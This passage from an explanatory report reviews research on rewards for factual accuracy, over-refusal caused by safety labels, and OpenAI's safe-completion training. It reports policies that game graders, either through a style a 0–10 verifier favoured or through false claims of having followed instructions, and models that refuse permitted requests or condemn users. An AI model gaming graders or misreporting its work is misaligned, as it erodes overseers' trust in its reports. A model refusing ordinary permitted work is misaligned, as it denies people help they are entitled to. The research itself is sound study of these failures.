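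A better prompt therefore gave most of the benefit of search, at least on these questions. Tools can also distract a judge. In 9 of the 30 errors the researchers examined on other kinds of task, the judge had chosen the wrong tool, sometimes checking facts when the better answer was a safety refusal.

The effect on training can be much larger. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on everyday requests with factual content, and compared three rewards. The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests general chat quality with an AI judge.

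| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Overall quality from 0 to 10, judged without search | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Share of claims that retrieved pages support | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| 1 if nothing contradicts retrieved pages, otherwise 0 | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Both rewards that used retrieval greatly reduced errors, while the judge without retrieval made long answers slightly less accurate. That judge scored overall quality and not just facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The form of the score also mattered. When the researchers gave the same verifier the same documents but had it rate factuality from 0 to 10, the policy learned to exploit the verifier by writing in a style it scored highly.

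With the all-or-nothing reward, the model mostly cut false claims. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions from PopQA, it abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22% to 40%. When told to answer every question, it did as well as before training, so training had not erased the facts from the model.

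The reward for short answers is riskier than these results suggest. A right answer and "I don't know" both earn 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so a model that maximised only this reward would abstain unless it was 100% certain. Chen and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to keep the model answering, and they stopped training if its score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. When they weakened the penalty in a separate comparison, the model gave short, uninformative answers.

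Tools also help with requirements that a grader can check by computation. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, describe a request for an answer containing the letter p at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. A judge that could run a program preferred the answer with 16 in all six trials, while a judge that only read the answers preferred the one with 13 in all six.

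Liu and Wang then trained policies on each judge's verdicts. After training with the reading judge, the policy explicitly claimed in 56 of 541 answers that it had followed the instructions, up from 1 before training. The share of prompts on which it actually followed all of them fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Training with the program-running judge raised the share to 76.0%. Training with a second reading judge also raised it, to 75.0%, so reading alone doesn't explain the failure. Still, a claim of compliance may sway a judge that only reads, though it can't change a program's letter count.

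### What a factual criterion has to specify

A criterion such as "the answer is accurate" leaves the grader to decide what counts as evidence. A better criterion names the documents to use as evidence, or includes the expected fact with its source. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs. Language models with web search proposed the criteria, and human annotators checked them against the cited pages.

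The rubric writer also has to decide how much support a claim needs. Passing any claim that the evidence doesn't contradict suits a patchy collection of documents, but it lets through invented details that no document mentions. If the documents are a closed set that is supposed to contain the answer, it is better to require that the evidence support each claim, though a true statement will then fail whenever the search misses the right page.

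The standard also has to apply to negative claims, as Qin and colleagues discovered with a question about vitamin D and mortality. Their certificate originally penalised only the claim that vitamin D helps, so "No, it does not reduce mortality" passed as honest, although the evidence was insufficient and included a significant result in the other direction. They rewrote the certificate to reject unjustified certainty either way.

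Finally, the scoring has to separate silence from error. GAMUT gives 1 for a criterion that the answer meets, 0.5 for one it partly meets, 0 for one it misses and −2 for one it contradicts. With $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ as the respective counts, the score for criteria of equal importance is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

Suppose a cautious answer meets six of ten criteria and leaves out the other four, while a bolder one meets seven and contradicts three. If only the criteria met are counted, the bolder answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Under GAMUT's formula, the cautious answer still scores 0.60, but the bolder one drops to 0.08.

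This keeps an omission from being treated as an error, but a response stating that the evidence doesn't answer the question would still score 0. That is reasonable for GAMUT, whose questions have answers. For the ivermectin question, however, acknowledging the gap is the correct response and needs its own presence criterion. It could read: "Using only the supplied documents, states that they give no probability of preventing infection because they report no prevention trials; any percentage, or a claim that the drug does not work, fails." Because this criterion names a specific gap in specific documents, a model also can't earn the credit by answering "I don't know" to questions that the documents do answer.

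## How do safety labelling rules cause or prevent over-refusal?

A grader can usually tell whether a refusal was right from the request and the content policy alone. Safety labels can still teach a model to refuse too much if they reward refusals of dangerous requests but rarely penalize refusals of harmless ones, because the model can then easily score well by refusing everything.

### How harmlessness labels came to reward evasion

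Anthropic encountered over-refusal in an early assistant. Crowdworkers had labelled helpfulness and harm in separate conversations (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For the harm labels, they tried to elicit harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the model's two replies. The conversation continued from that reply, but training treated the other reply as better.

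"I can't answer that" probably gets a very good score under such labels. A model only has to recognise a dangerous request to give this response, which is easier than learning to be helpful. At one stage, the trained models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Picking the worse reply also meant that every conversation had already gone wrong by the second turn, so the data contained few good replies to a hostile user. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator" model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. In the meantime, they reduced over-refusal by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, without changing the labels.

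Eight months later, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the old labels had probably favoured evasive answers. They gave raters a new instruction to prefer the thoughtful answer that explains its objection when two answers are about equally harmless. But the instruction applied only to comparisons of finished models, and the human labels used for training still came from the earlier period.

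The new instruction changed the finished models' scores. The harmlessness score of the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness fell late in training, probably because the model was becoming more evasive. Its lead over a model trained only to be helpful was also much smaller than in the earlier paper. The team had also changed its crowdworker supplier, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

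The model trained on AI harmlessness labels was "virtually never evasive". The new instruction to raters can't be the reason, because the ratings collected under it were never used in training. A likelier reason is that the model was first trained to imitate revised answers, which rarely evaded the request. The researchers also rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers and thought this helped, but they didn't measure the effect. With too much training, the model added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

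### Rules that depend on the request

OpenAI tried to prevent over-refusal by writing down which requests a model should refuse and what a good refusal looks like. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that without such detail, some raters favoured replies to self-harm requests that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

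Their method starts with two documents. A content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then assigns one of three responses to each category:

- A hard refusal briefly apologises and says that the model can't help.
- A soft refusal, used for self-harm, acknowledges the user's emotional state but declines to provide methods.
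- Compliance answers the request in full. It covers permitted requests close to the boundary, such as classifying a hateful text.

The researchers broke these responses down into 21 yes-or-no propositions, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or judgmental language. An AI grader estimates the probability that each one is true. Rules then sort answers into five classes, from ideal to disallowed, depending on the response the request calls for. For example, a hard refusal must include a statement that the model can't help, but the same statement counts against an answer to a permitted request.

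The reward for answer $y$ adds these judgements to an ordinary helpfulness score:

$$R_{\text{total}}(y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the probability of a proposition or class, and $w_i$ is its weight. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on comparisons that include no unsafe requests. To choose the weights, the researchers collected pairs of answers in which the rules rank one above the other, and minimised the average hinge loss:

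$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - [R_{\text{total}}(\text{better}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse})]\bigr)$$

A pair adds to this loss until the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so an ordinary laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

### Ranking four answers to one request

For each prompt that called for a refusal, an AI model wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The table shows how this might look for a malware request, using invented scores. Stating an inability to help adds 1.5 points, judgmental or irrelevant remarks subtract 1.5, and forbidden content subtracts 2.

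| Answer | Rank under the rules | Helpfulness score | Adjustment from rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 1 | 0.2 | +1.5 | 1.7 |
| A refusal that calls the request reprehensible | Joint 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| A refusal that goes on to ask whether the user likes pizza | Joint 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Working malware | 4 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

When answers are scored on helpfulness alone, the malware ranks first, and the average loss over the five ranked pairs is 1.48. With the adjustments, every better answer scores at least 1.1 points above the worse one and the loss is zero, so larger weights would bring no benefit. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, this leaves the helpfulness model free to judge matters such as writing style. OpenAI says it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

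### Results on the large model

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model similar in size to GPT-4. One was trained only on helpfulness data, another was also trained on human safety labels, and the third was trained with the rule-based reward. Members of the team judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They labelled 283 of the prompts as permitted and 70 as calling for a hard refusal.

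An automated grader also scored answers to XSTest and to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A moderation model had flagged all the WildChat prompts as unsafe.

| Training | Safe answers, human judges | Permitted prompts not refused, human judges | Safe answers, flagged WildChat prompts | Permitted prompts not refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
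| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

The first column makes the helpfulness-only model look safer than it is because the column includes answers to permitted prompts, which are rarely unsafe. The gap is much larger on the WildChat prompts.

The model trained on human labels refused 15.3% of permitted prompts in the human evaluation but only 4.5% on XSTest, which supplied most of those prompts. Many of its over-refusals therefore probably came from real requests that the moderation model had flagged but the judges considered acceptable. In one example, it declined to explain the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

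The rule-based model scored 2.7 percentage points lower on safety than the model trained on human labels, but its rate of answering permitted prompts was 12.3 points higher. Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based model because the harmonic mean of its two rates is higher, at 97.1% against 91.7%. That mean gives the two rates equal importance, so a developer worried about rare but catastrophic misuse could reasonably choose the model trained on human labels.

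### What else differed between the models

The wording of the rules probably explains little of this gap, because the human raters worked from similar instructions. They gave 7 points to a perfect refusal, fewer to a long-winded one, and 1 to an answer with forbidden content. But the two models also learned from different example answers, which people wrote or chose for one model and AI generated for the other. The rule-based method used automatic labels to decide which prompts called for a refusal, and people agreed with only 85% of its "permitted" labels.

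Another difference is that the rules scored each answer directly during reinforcement learning, while the human labels were used to train a reward model and made up only about 1% of its data.

Experiments on a medium-sized model separate some of these effects. An automated grader scored all of them.

| Training of the medium-sized model | Safe answers | Permitted prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
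| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Human labels | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Human labels plus rule-based reward | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based reward with AI-written examples | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Rule-based reward without those examples | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| AI-written examples without the rule-based reward | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Rule-based reward with heavy, hand-set weights | 98.6% | 87.7% |

The cleanest comparison is between the model trained on human labels with and without the rule-based reward, because the example answers, reward model and prompts stayed the same. Adding the reward cut over-refusal from 24.7% to 8.3% but lowered safety by three points. Without the AI-written examples, the rule-based model refused about five points more of the permitted prompts.

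The rules seem to have improved the trade-off between safety and over-refusal, rather than simply making the model less cautious. With the hand-set weights, the model was nearly as safe as the one trained on human labels and still answered permitted prompts at a rate 12 points higher. The automated grader checked the same propositions that the rule-based reward used in training, which could favour models trained with that reward, but on the large models it ranked the three versions in the same order as the human judges did.

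### Too few low-rated refusals

These comparisons use the second model trained on human labels. The first got a perfect safety score because it refused every permitted prompt in the test set.

Mu and colleagues traced this over-refusal to the raters' instructions, which required varied answers to each prompt but did not specify how often to include a refusal of a permitted request. Only a third of the permitted prompts had a low-rated refusal among their answers. The data therefore contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The resulting reward model scored refusals of permitted prompts almost as highly as helpful answers.

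Suppose, as a simplification, that there are three good refusals for every bad one, and that each good refusal wins one comparison and each bad refusal loses one. A reward model that ignored the prompt would learn that refusals win 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it would score refusals $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, above the responses they were compared with. With equal numbers of good and bad refusals, ignoring the prompt would predict no better than chance, so the reward model would have to learn which requests deserve a refusal.

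The original model refused everything because the data lacked comparisons that would have taught the reward model when refusing was wrong. Rater error did not explain the failure. To fix it, the researchers replaced one of the imperfect answers to every permitted prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The retrained model no longer refused everything, but it still refused 15.3% of permitted prompts in the human evaluation.

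*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's technical report on an open model, describes data built to avoid this gap. For each safe prompt, the developers generated a needless refusal and labelled it worse than a safe, helpful answer. Other production datasets are harder to check for this balance. Von Recum and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI's experiments used a simplified content policy covering four areas, and that the company had published neither its production policy nor the training data.

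Example answers can also cause over-refusal, before any reward is involved. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned to imitate refusals of toxic prompts alongside ordinary training examples. Two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters then resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20%. The over-refusal appeared early in training.

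### How weak graders and prompt mixes change refusal rates

Even with balanced rules, a weak grader can reward the wrong answer. Mu and colleagues applied the same rules with graders of four sizes and measured how often the combined reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one.

| Grader | Propositions judged correctly | Ranking errors, prompts to hard-refuse | Ranking errors, permitted prompts |
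|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 44% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 75% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 94% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Weak graders made most of their mistakes on permitted prompts. This fits the training results, in which larger graders reduced over-refusal but left safety about the same. Refusal style was good with the smallest and largest graders and worse with the middle sizes. The researchers suggest that the model trained with the smallest grader mainly learned to refuse, and learned to do it well.

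The mix of training prompts also changed the refusal rate. The main runs used equal numbers of permitted prompts and prompts that called for a hard refusal. Raising the share of hard-refusal prompts under the same rules made the model safer but increased over-refusal. Two developers could therefore apply identical rules and release models with quite different refusal rates.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that adding ambiguous prompts to training reduced refusals without making the model less safe. It also reports that separate rewards for safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones gave a better trade-off between the two than a single preference score for all prompts.

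Including harmless prompts in training doesn't guarantee that a model will keep answering them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on harmless, grey-area and harmful prompts, with a judge designed to score answers to all of them. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to the starting model, while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later training stage reversed much of both changes, leaving refusals of harmful requests roughly 4% above their starting level and compliance with harmless ones slightly below its starting level.

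### Putting a price on refusal

Developers can also penalize every refusal. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares two rewards for Qwen3-4B on the same kind of harmful prompts. The first gave 1 point for an answer that a safety classifier judged safe and 0 for any other. The second used a helpfulness score but capped it at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe answers. In the results below, the model answered without written reasoning.

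| Reward | Safe answers, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe answers, judged by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Helpfulness with caps | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

With no penalty for refusing, the model had a refusal rate of 96.6%. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and the technical report doesn't specify which of them the rate covers. If it covers all of them, the model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts, because refusing every harmful one would bring the rate to only 90.5%. If it covers only the harmful prompts, it doesn't measure over-refusal.

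Unlike OpenAI's rules, the capped reward penalises refusals even when the content policy calls for them. It pushes the model towards safe answers that still engage with a harmful request, which makes safety harder to judge. The two judges nearly agreed about the model that refused almost everything, but differed by 11.6 points on the one that seldom refused. The experiment also added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

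*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) follows OpenAI's approach more closely by making the reward depend on the prompt. A safe answer to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. On a merely sensitive prompt, a safe answer earns 0.5 points, and complying earns another 1.0.

### Changing the labels and nothing else

The experiments so far changed the reward along with the data, the grader or the training method. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) kept the prompts and pairs of answers fixed and changed only which answer in each pair counted as better. Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B-it with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

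A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, recorded facts about each request and answer, such as the topic, whether the user wanted actionable steps and whether the answer was a refusal. Eight fixed rules turned these facts into a verdict. Helpful compliance ranked highest, followed by justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

In the original version, Llama reread the request alongside each answer. It described the same request differently for the two answers in 291 of 481 pairs, so the answer was influencing how it interpreted the request. Lyu and Rahmani then had Llama describe each request once, without seeing either answer, and used that description for both. This reversed 65 of the 465 labels used in training.

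Across five training runs for each set of labels, the new labels reduced refusals of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones by 3.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 4.2), to 40.8%. Refusals of toxic prompts did not change detectably.

The researchers also gave Llama the rules in ordinary sentences and had it label the pairs directly. Its labels differed from the rule-based ones on 93 of 443 pairs, and the model trained on Llama's labels refused 5.1 percentage points more of the harmless prompts than the model trained on the rule-based labels. This is some evidence that asking for specific facts and then applying fixed rules reduces over-refusal. However, the rule-based system had helped select the pairs, so the comparison may not hold for other data. The refusal counts came from a simple text-matching program, which did not check whether the other answers were useful or safe.

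The recorded facts also help identify where the labels might be wrong. Lyu and Rahmani compared Llama's descriptions of requests with the most common verdict of six human raters. Llama marked 43 prompts as requesting actionable steps when the raters did not, and it missed none that the raters marked. The rules call for refusing any such request on a sensitive topic, so this mistake can cause a needless refusal to be labelled "justified" and a useful answer to be labelled "harmful compliance".

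## What changes when a refusal is graded for its usefulness?

Labelling rules can teach a model which requests to refuse, but two justified refusals may differ greatly in how much they help the user. One may consist only of "I can't help with that", while another explains the problem and suggests a safe way to reach the same goal. If a rubric gives both full marks, training does not favour the second. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for its GPT-5 models, scores every answer to a sensitive request, including refusals, for usefulness as well as safety.

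### From judging requests to judging answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method and the problem behind it. OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply in full or to refuse, depending on what the request implied about the user's intent. This works badly for dual-use requests, where the answer has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when a question about pyrotechnics read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same details when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

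OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy called for a refusal whenever a request sought advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled one that did. The new test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may now give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not instructions that a thief could follow. The model should still refuse to give even general information if the user states a clear intent to cause harm.

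Training has two stages. First, a reasoning model reads the policy and answers safety-related prompts in one of three ways: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe examples, and the new model learns to imitate the rest without seeing the policy text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, answer $i$ earns the reward

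$$r_i = h_i \, s_i$$

The safety score $s_i$ is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score $h_i$ also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high $h_i$ by doing what the user asked, or by giving clear reasons and relevant alternatives that serve the user's wider goals.

### Three answers to one request

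Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. The table gives invented scores for three answers.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| A general overview of the risk, with ways to protect a car | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Instructions that a thief could follow | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

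A reward for safety alone would score the first two answers equally. The average ranks the overview first but scores the instructions nearly as high as the refusal. The product gives the instructions a score of zero, however useful they are. If GRPO compared these three answers, the bare refusal would get an advantage of about −0.51. Its advantage would be positive if the only other answers in the group were unsafe.

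Multiplying the two scores can still reward a model for adding useful detail that breaks the policy slightly, because the safety score has intermediate values. An answer with a safety score of 0.8 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 would earn 0.72, more than the fully safe overview. A developer could prevent this by setting the reward to zero below a chosen safety score.

### The matched comparison

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. Both versions had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training data. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT conversations and sampled four answers to each from both versions. An AI grader classed each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious. Graders also marked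 each answer as safe or unsafe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4.

Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on malicious ones.

The rating scale accounts for part of that last gain. It gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2, partial help or a concrete alternative 3, and a full answer 4. A model that learns to add alternatives to its refusals will score higher by definition. The refusal-trained version was not rewarded for doing this, so the test favours the version whose reward resembled the scale.

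Human reviewers provided a more independent check. Three to five reviewers compared the two versions' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They didn't know which model had written which answer, and they judged safety by their own standards instead of OpenAI's policy. The table also shows a second comparison, between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

| Models compared | Share of answers rated safe | Share of comparisons judged more helpful |
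|---|---|---|
| Matched pair, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Matched pair, safe-completion training | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The reviewers rated the remaining comparisons as ties. In the matched pair, helpfulness improved a lot and safety improved a little. The results for o3 and GPT-5 look similar but are weaker evidence, because those models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

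Even the matched pair can't isolate the effect of multiplying safety by helpfulness. The safe-completion version also learned from different example answers, and the same overhaul included a rewritten policy. A third version with the new examples and the old reward would have helped separate these effects, but Yuan and colleagues report no such run.

### How serious the remaining failures are

Another AI grader rated how harmful the unsafe answers were, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In both pairs of models, the one with safe-completion training had fewer moderate and severe failures and more minor ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

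These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so a model could lower them just by producing more minor failures. That doesn't explain the whole shift, because the researchers found the same pattern when they counted all answers. In the matched pair, human reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers from the safe-completion version.

On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, however, the AI grader rated the safe-completion version slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additional failures were probably minor. A product reward could cause these failures, since it lets extra helpfulness make up for a small violation, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

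### What people value in a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate answers while playing the role of a user. Each person saw eight questions, four with a harmless motive and four with a harmful one. A request for classic jokes, for instance, came either from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wanted to adapt the jokes to offend people. GPT-4o had written five answers to each question:

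- A direct refusal declines without a reason.
- An explained refusal gives a reason.
- A redirection declines and offers related information.
- A partial answer is deliberately vague and doesn't mention that anything is missing.
- A full answer gives specific information.

Half the participants got full answers when their motive was harmless and one of the other four response types when it was harmful. The other half got the reverse. The table shows how far each type fell below a full answer on 7-point scales. The last two columns separate the two motives by combining coefficients from the study's regression.

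| Type of answer | Helpfulness | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness, harmless motive | Ethical appropriateness, harmful motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −2.63 | −3.05 | −1.66 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −1.10 | −1.92 | −0.97 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −1.77 | −2.02 | −1.41 |
| Partial answer | −1.42 | −0.94 | −0.66 | −0.56 |

People preferred full answers even when they had been assigned a harmful motive. Partial answers came second on every measure. Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent and appropriate, but only a little more helpful.

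Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the type of answer explained 21.9% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the user's motive explained only 0.04%. The 0.04% figure understates the importance of motive, because it averages over cases where a full answer was right and cases where it was wrong. Answers that didn't suit the motive scored 0.38 points lower on appropriateness, which is still small compared with the average difference of 2.36 points between direct refusals and full answers.

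People with harmless motives marked refusals down more than people with harmful motives did, according to the combined coefficients in the regression table. The researchers conclude the opposite, but the regression doesn't support them. It has separate terms for the motive, the type of answer and whether the two matched. In this design the first two determine the third, so only the combined coefficients have a clear meaning, not the individual ones.

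There are good reasons not to train directly on ratings like these. Partial answers scored slightly better on transparency than explained refusals even though they concealed what they had left out, apparently because participants couldn't see the omission. The questions also looked innocent, and the researchers screened out harmful answers, so the study tested how people react to vague answers but not whether those answers are safe. People playing a malicious user may also not react as a real one would.

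### Whether reward models agree

Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rank the same types of answer. They often ranked the partial answer below every kind of refusal, and several ranked the direct refusal first when the prompt stated a harmful motive. On a second set of questions that looked harmful, two reward models ranked the full answer first regardless of the motive. Training with different reward models could therefore produce quite different refusal styles.

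Reward models may be right to mark down partial answers, even though users disagree, because a deliberately vague answer is a poor reply to a harmless question and less honest than an open refusal. Their preference for bare refusals over explained ones is harder to defend, because users rated explained refusals higher and a refusal can include a reason without revealing anything dangerous. Safe-completion training can avoid this problem because its helpfulness score explicitly rewards giving reasons and alternatives.

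### Whether partial answers leak harmful detail

Unlike a bare refusal, a partial answer may include detail that helps someone do harm. In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, said that safe completion was less effective at preventing unsafe output than OpenAI's earlier refusals, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). Booth (2025), in *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*, reports that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers to the group's 120 prompts, compared with 52 from GPT-4o. The difference was most notable for prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

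This is weak evidence against safe completion, because the two models differ in many other ways and a gap of 11 answers could be chance. A larger test had the opposite result. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, and GPT-4o fully complied with 36 while GPT-5 did so with 14. However, they counted whether a model delivered what the user requested, so they would have missed harmful detail in an otherwise safe alternative.

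OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on difficult prompts. The share of acceptable answers rose from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for self-harm instructions, and from 87.4% to 93.3% for users who expressed an intent to harm themselves. If OpenAI trained both versions with the same general method, safe completion, at least some of the August version's failures were not inherent in that method.

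In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested leakage more directly. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, and gave them to 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. The table shows the results for the dual-use prompts, averaged over the models. The models almost never refused these prompts outright.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
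|---|---|---|
| General answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 22% | 52% |

General answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without instructions can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. Because the models chose which type of answer to give, they may have given general answers mostly to the riskiest prompts. Removing detail may still make a given answer safer, but a criterion that rewards an answer just for staying at a high level would reward many unsafe answers. Rewarding concrete help with a safer task looks better, though the same selection problem affects that comparison.

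Small changes in wording also affected whether answers were safe. When the researchers gave each model five versions of the same dual-use prompt, all five answers were safe in 53% of cases, all were unsafe in 21%, and the rest were mixed.

GPT-5.4, which Uppaal and colleagues describe as trained with safe completion, had the highest average score for safety multiplied by helpfulness, at 0.56 out of 1. This metric has the same form as OpenAI's training reward, which may have helped GPT-5.4. On safety alone, GPT-5.4 averaged about the same as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B but was more consistent across versions of the same task.

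The researchers also asked each model what kind of answer would be appropriate for the dual-use prompts that had drawn unsafe answers. GPT-5.4 often identified a limited answer or a refusal as appropriate. A clearer policy is unlikely to fix these failures, because the model could already apply the policy when asked. Training would need to penalise the unsafe detail where it appears in the answer.

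### Whether a useful answer should still say no

Partial answers can also leave users unsure whether anything was withheld. The partial answers in *Let Them Down Easy!* made this problem as severe as possible because they never mentioned a limit. Safe-completion training doesn't require this omission. In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 specified which details it wouldn't provide before pointing the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly keeps the refusal but adds explanations and alternatives by adjusting the model's internal activations.

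Explicit refusals in training examples may, however, make models refuse more harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on reasons for refusing with models trained on the same reasons plus a stock refusal sentence. The models trained on reasons alone complied with more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Replacing the stock sentence with 15 different wordings reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Repeating one phrase therefore explains part of the over-refusal, and including any refusal sentence seems to explain some of the rest. These models learned by imitation, so a reward for explicit refusals might have a different effect.

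### How refusals have changed

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify how each model refused. The table compares three OpenAI models, counting only answers that did not comply.

| Feature of the refusal | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no reason | 92% | 23% | 9% |
| Provides a safe alternative | 7% | 66% | 39% |
| Offers other help without providing it | 4% | 52% | 85% |
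| Apologises | 94% | 40% | 4% |
| Calls the request or its intent wrong | 4% | 55% | 61% |

The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is what one would expect if refusals were rewarded for giving reasons and alternatives, though OpenAI also changed much else. GPT-5.3 gave reasons even more often but provided fewer actual alternatives.

The newer models also condemn requests far more often. This may be a side effect of asking for reasons, since the easiest reason to give is that the request is harmful or unethical. Across all 16 models, about 40% of refusals to prompts about suicide and self-harm included such a judgement. Li and colleagues contrast this with clinical guidance to avoid judging the person, but they did not test how users reacted.

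Current system cards reveal less about refusal quality than their terminology suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "safe completion rate" as its main metric. This is the share of answers whose content and actions the policy allows, so a bare refusal would pass. The card for GPT-5.6 used a similar measure called "not_unsafe". Neither metric shows whether a justified refusal helped the user, though OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra adds fewer excessive or judgmental caveats than earlier models.

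### Criteria for a useful refusal

The evidence supports more specific criteria than "refuses helpfully". The wording below is illustrative.

| Criterion | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
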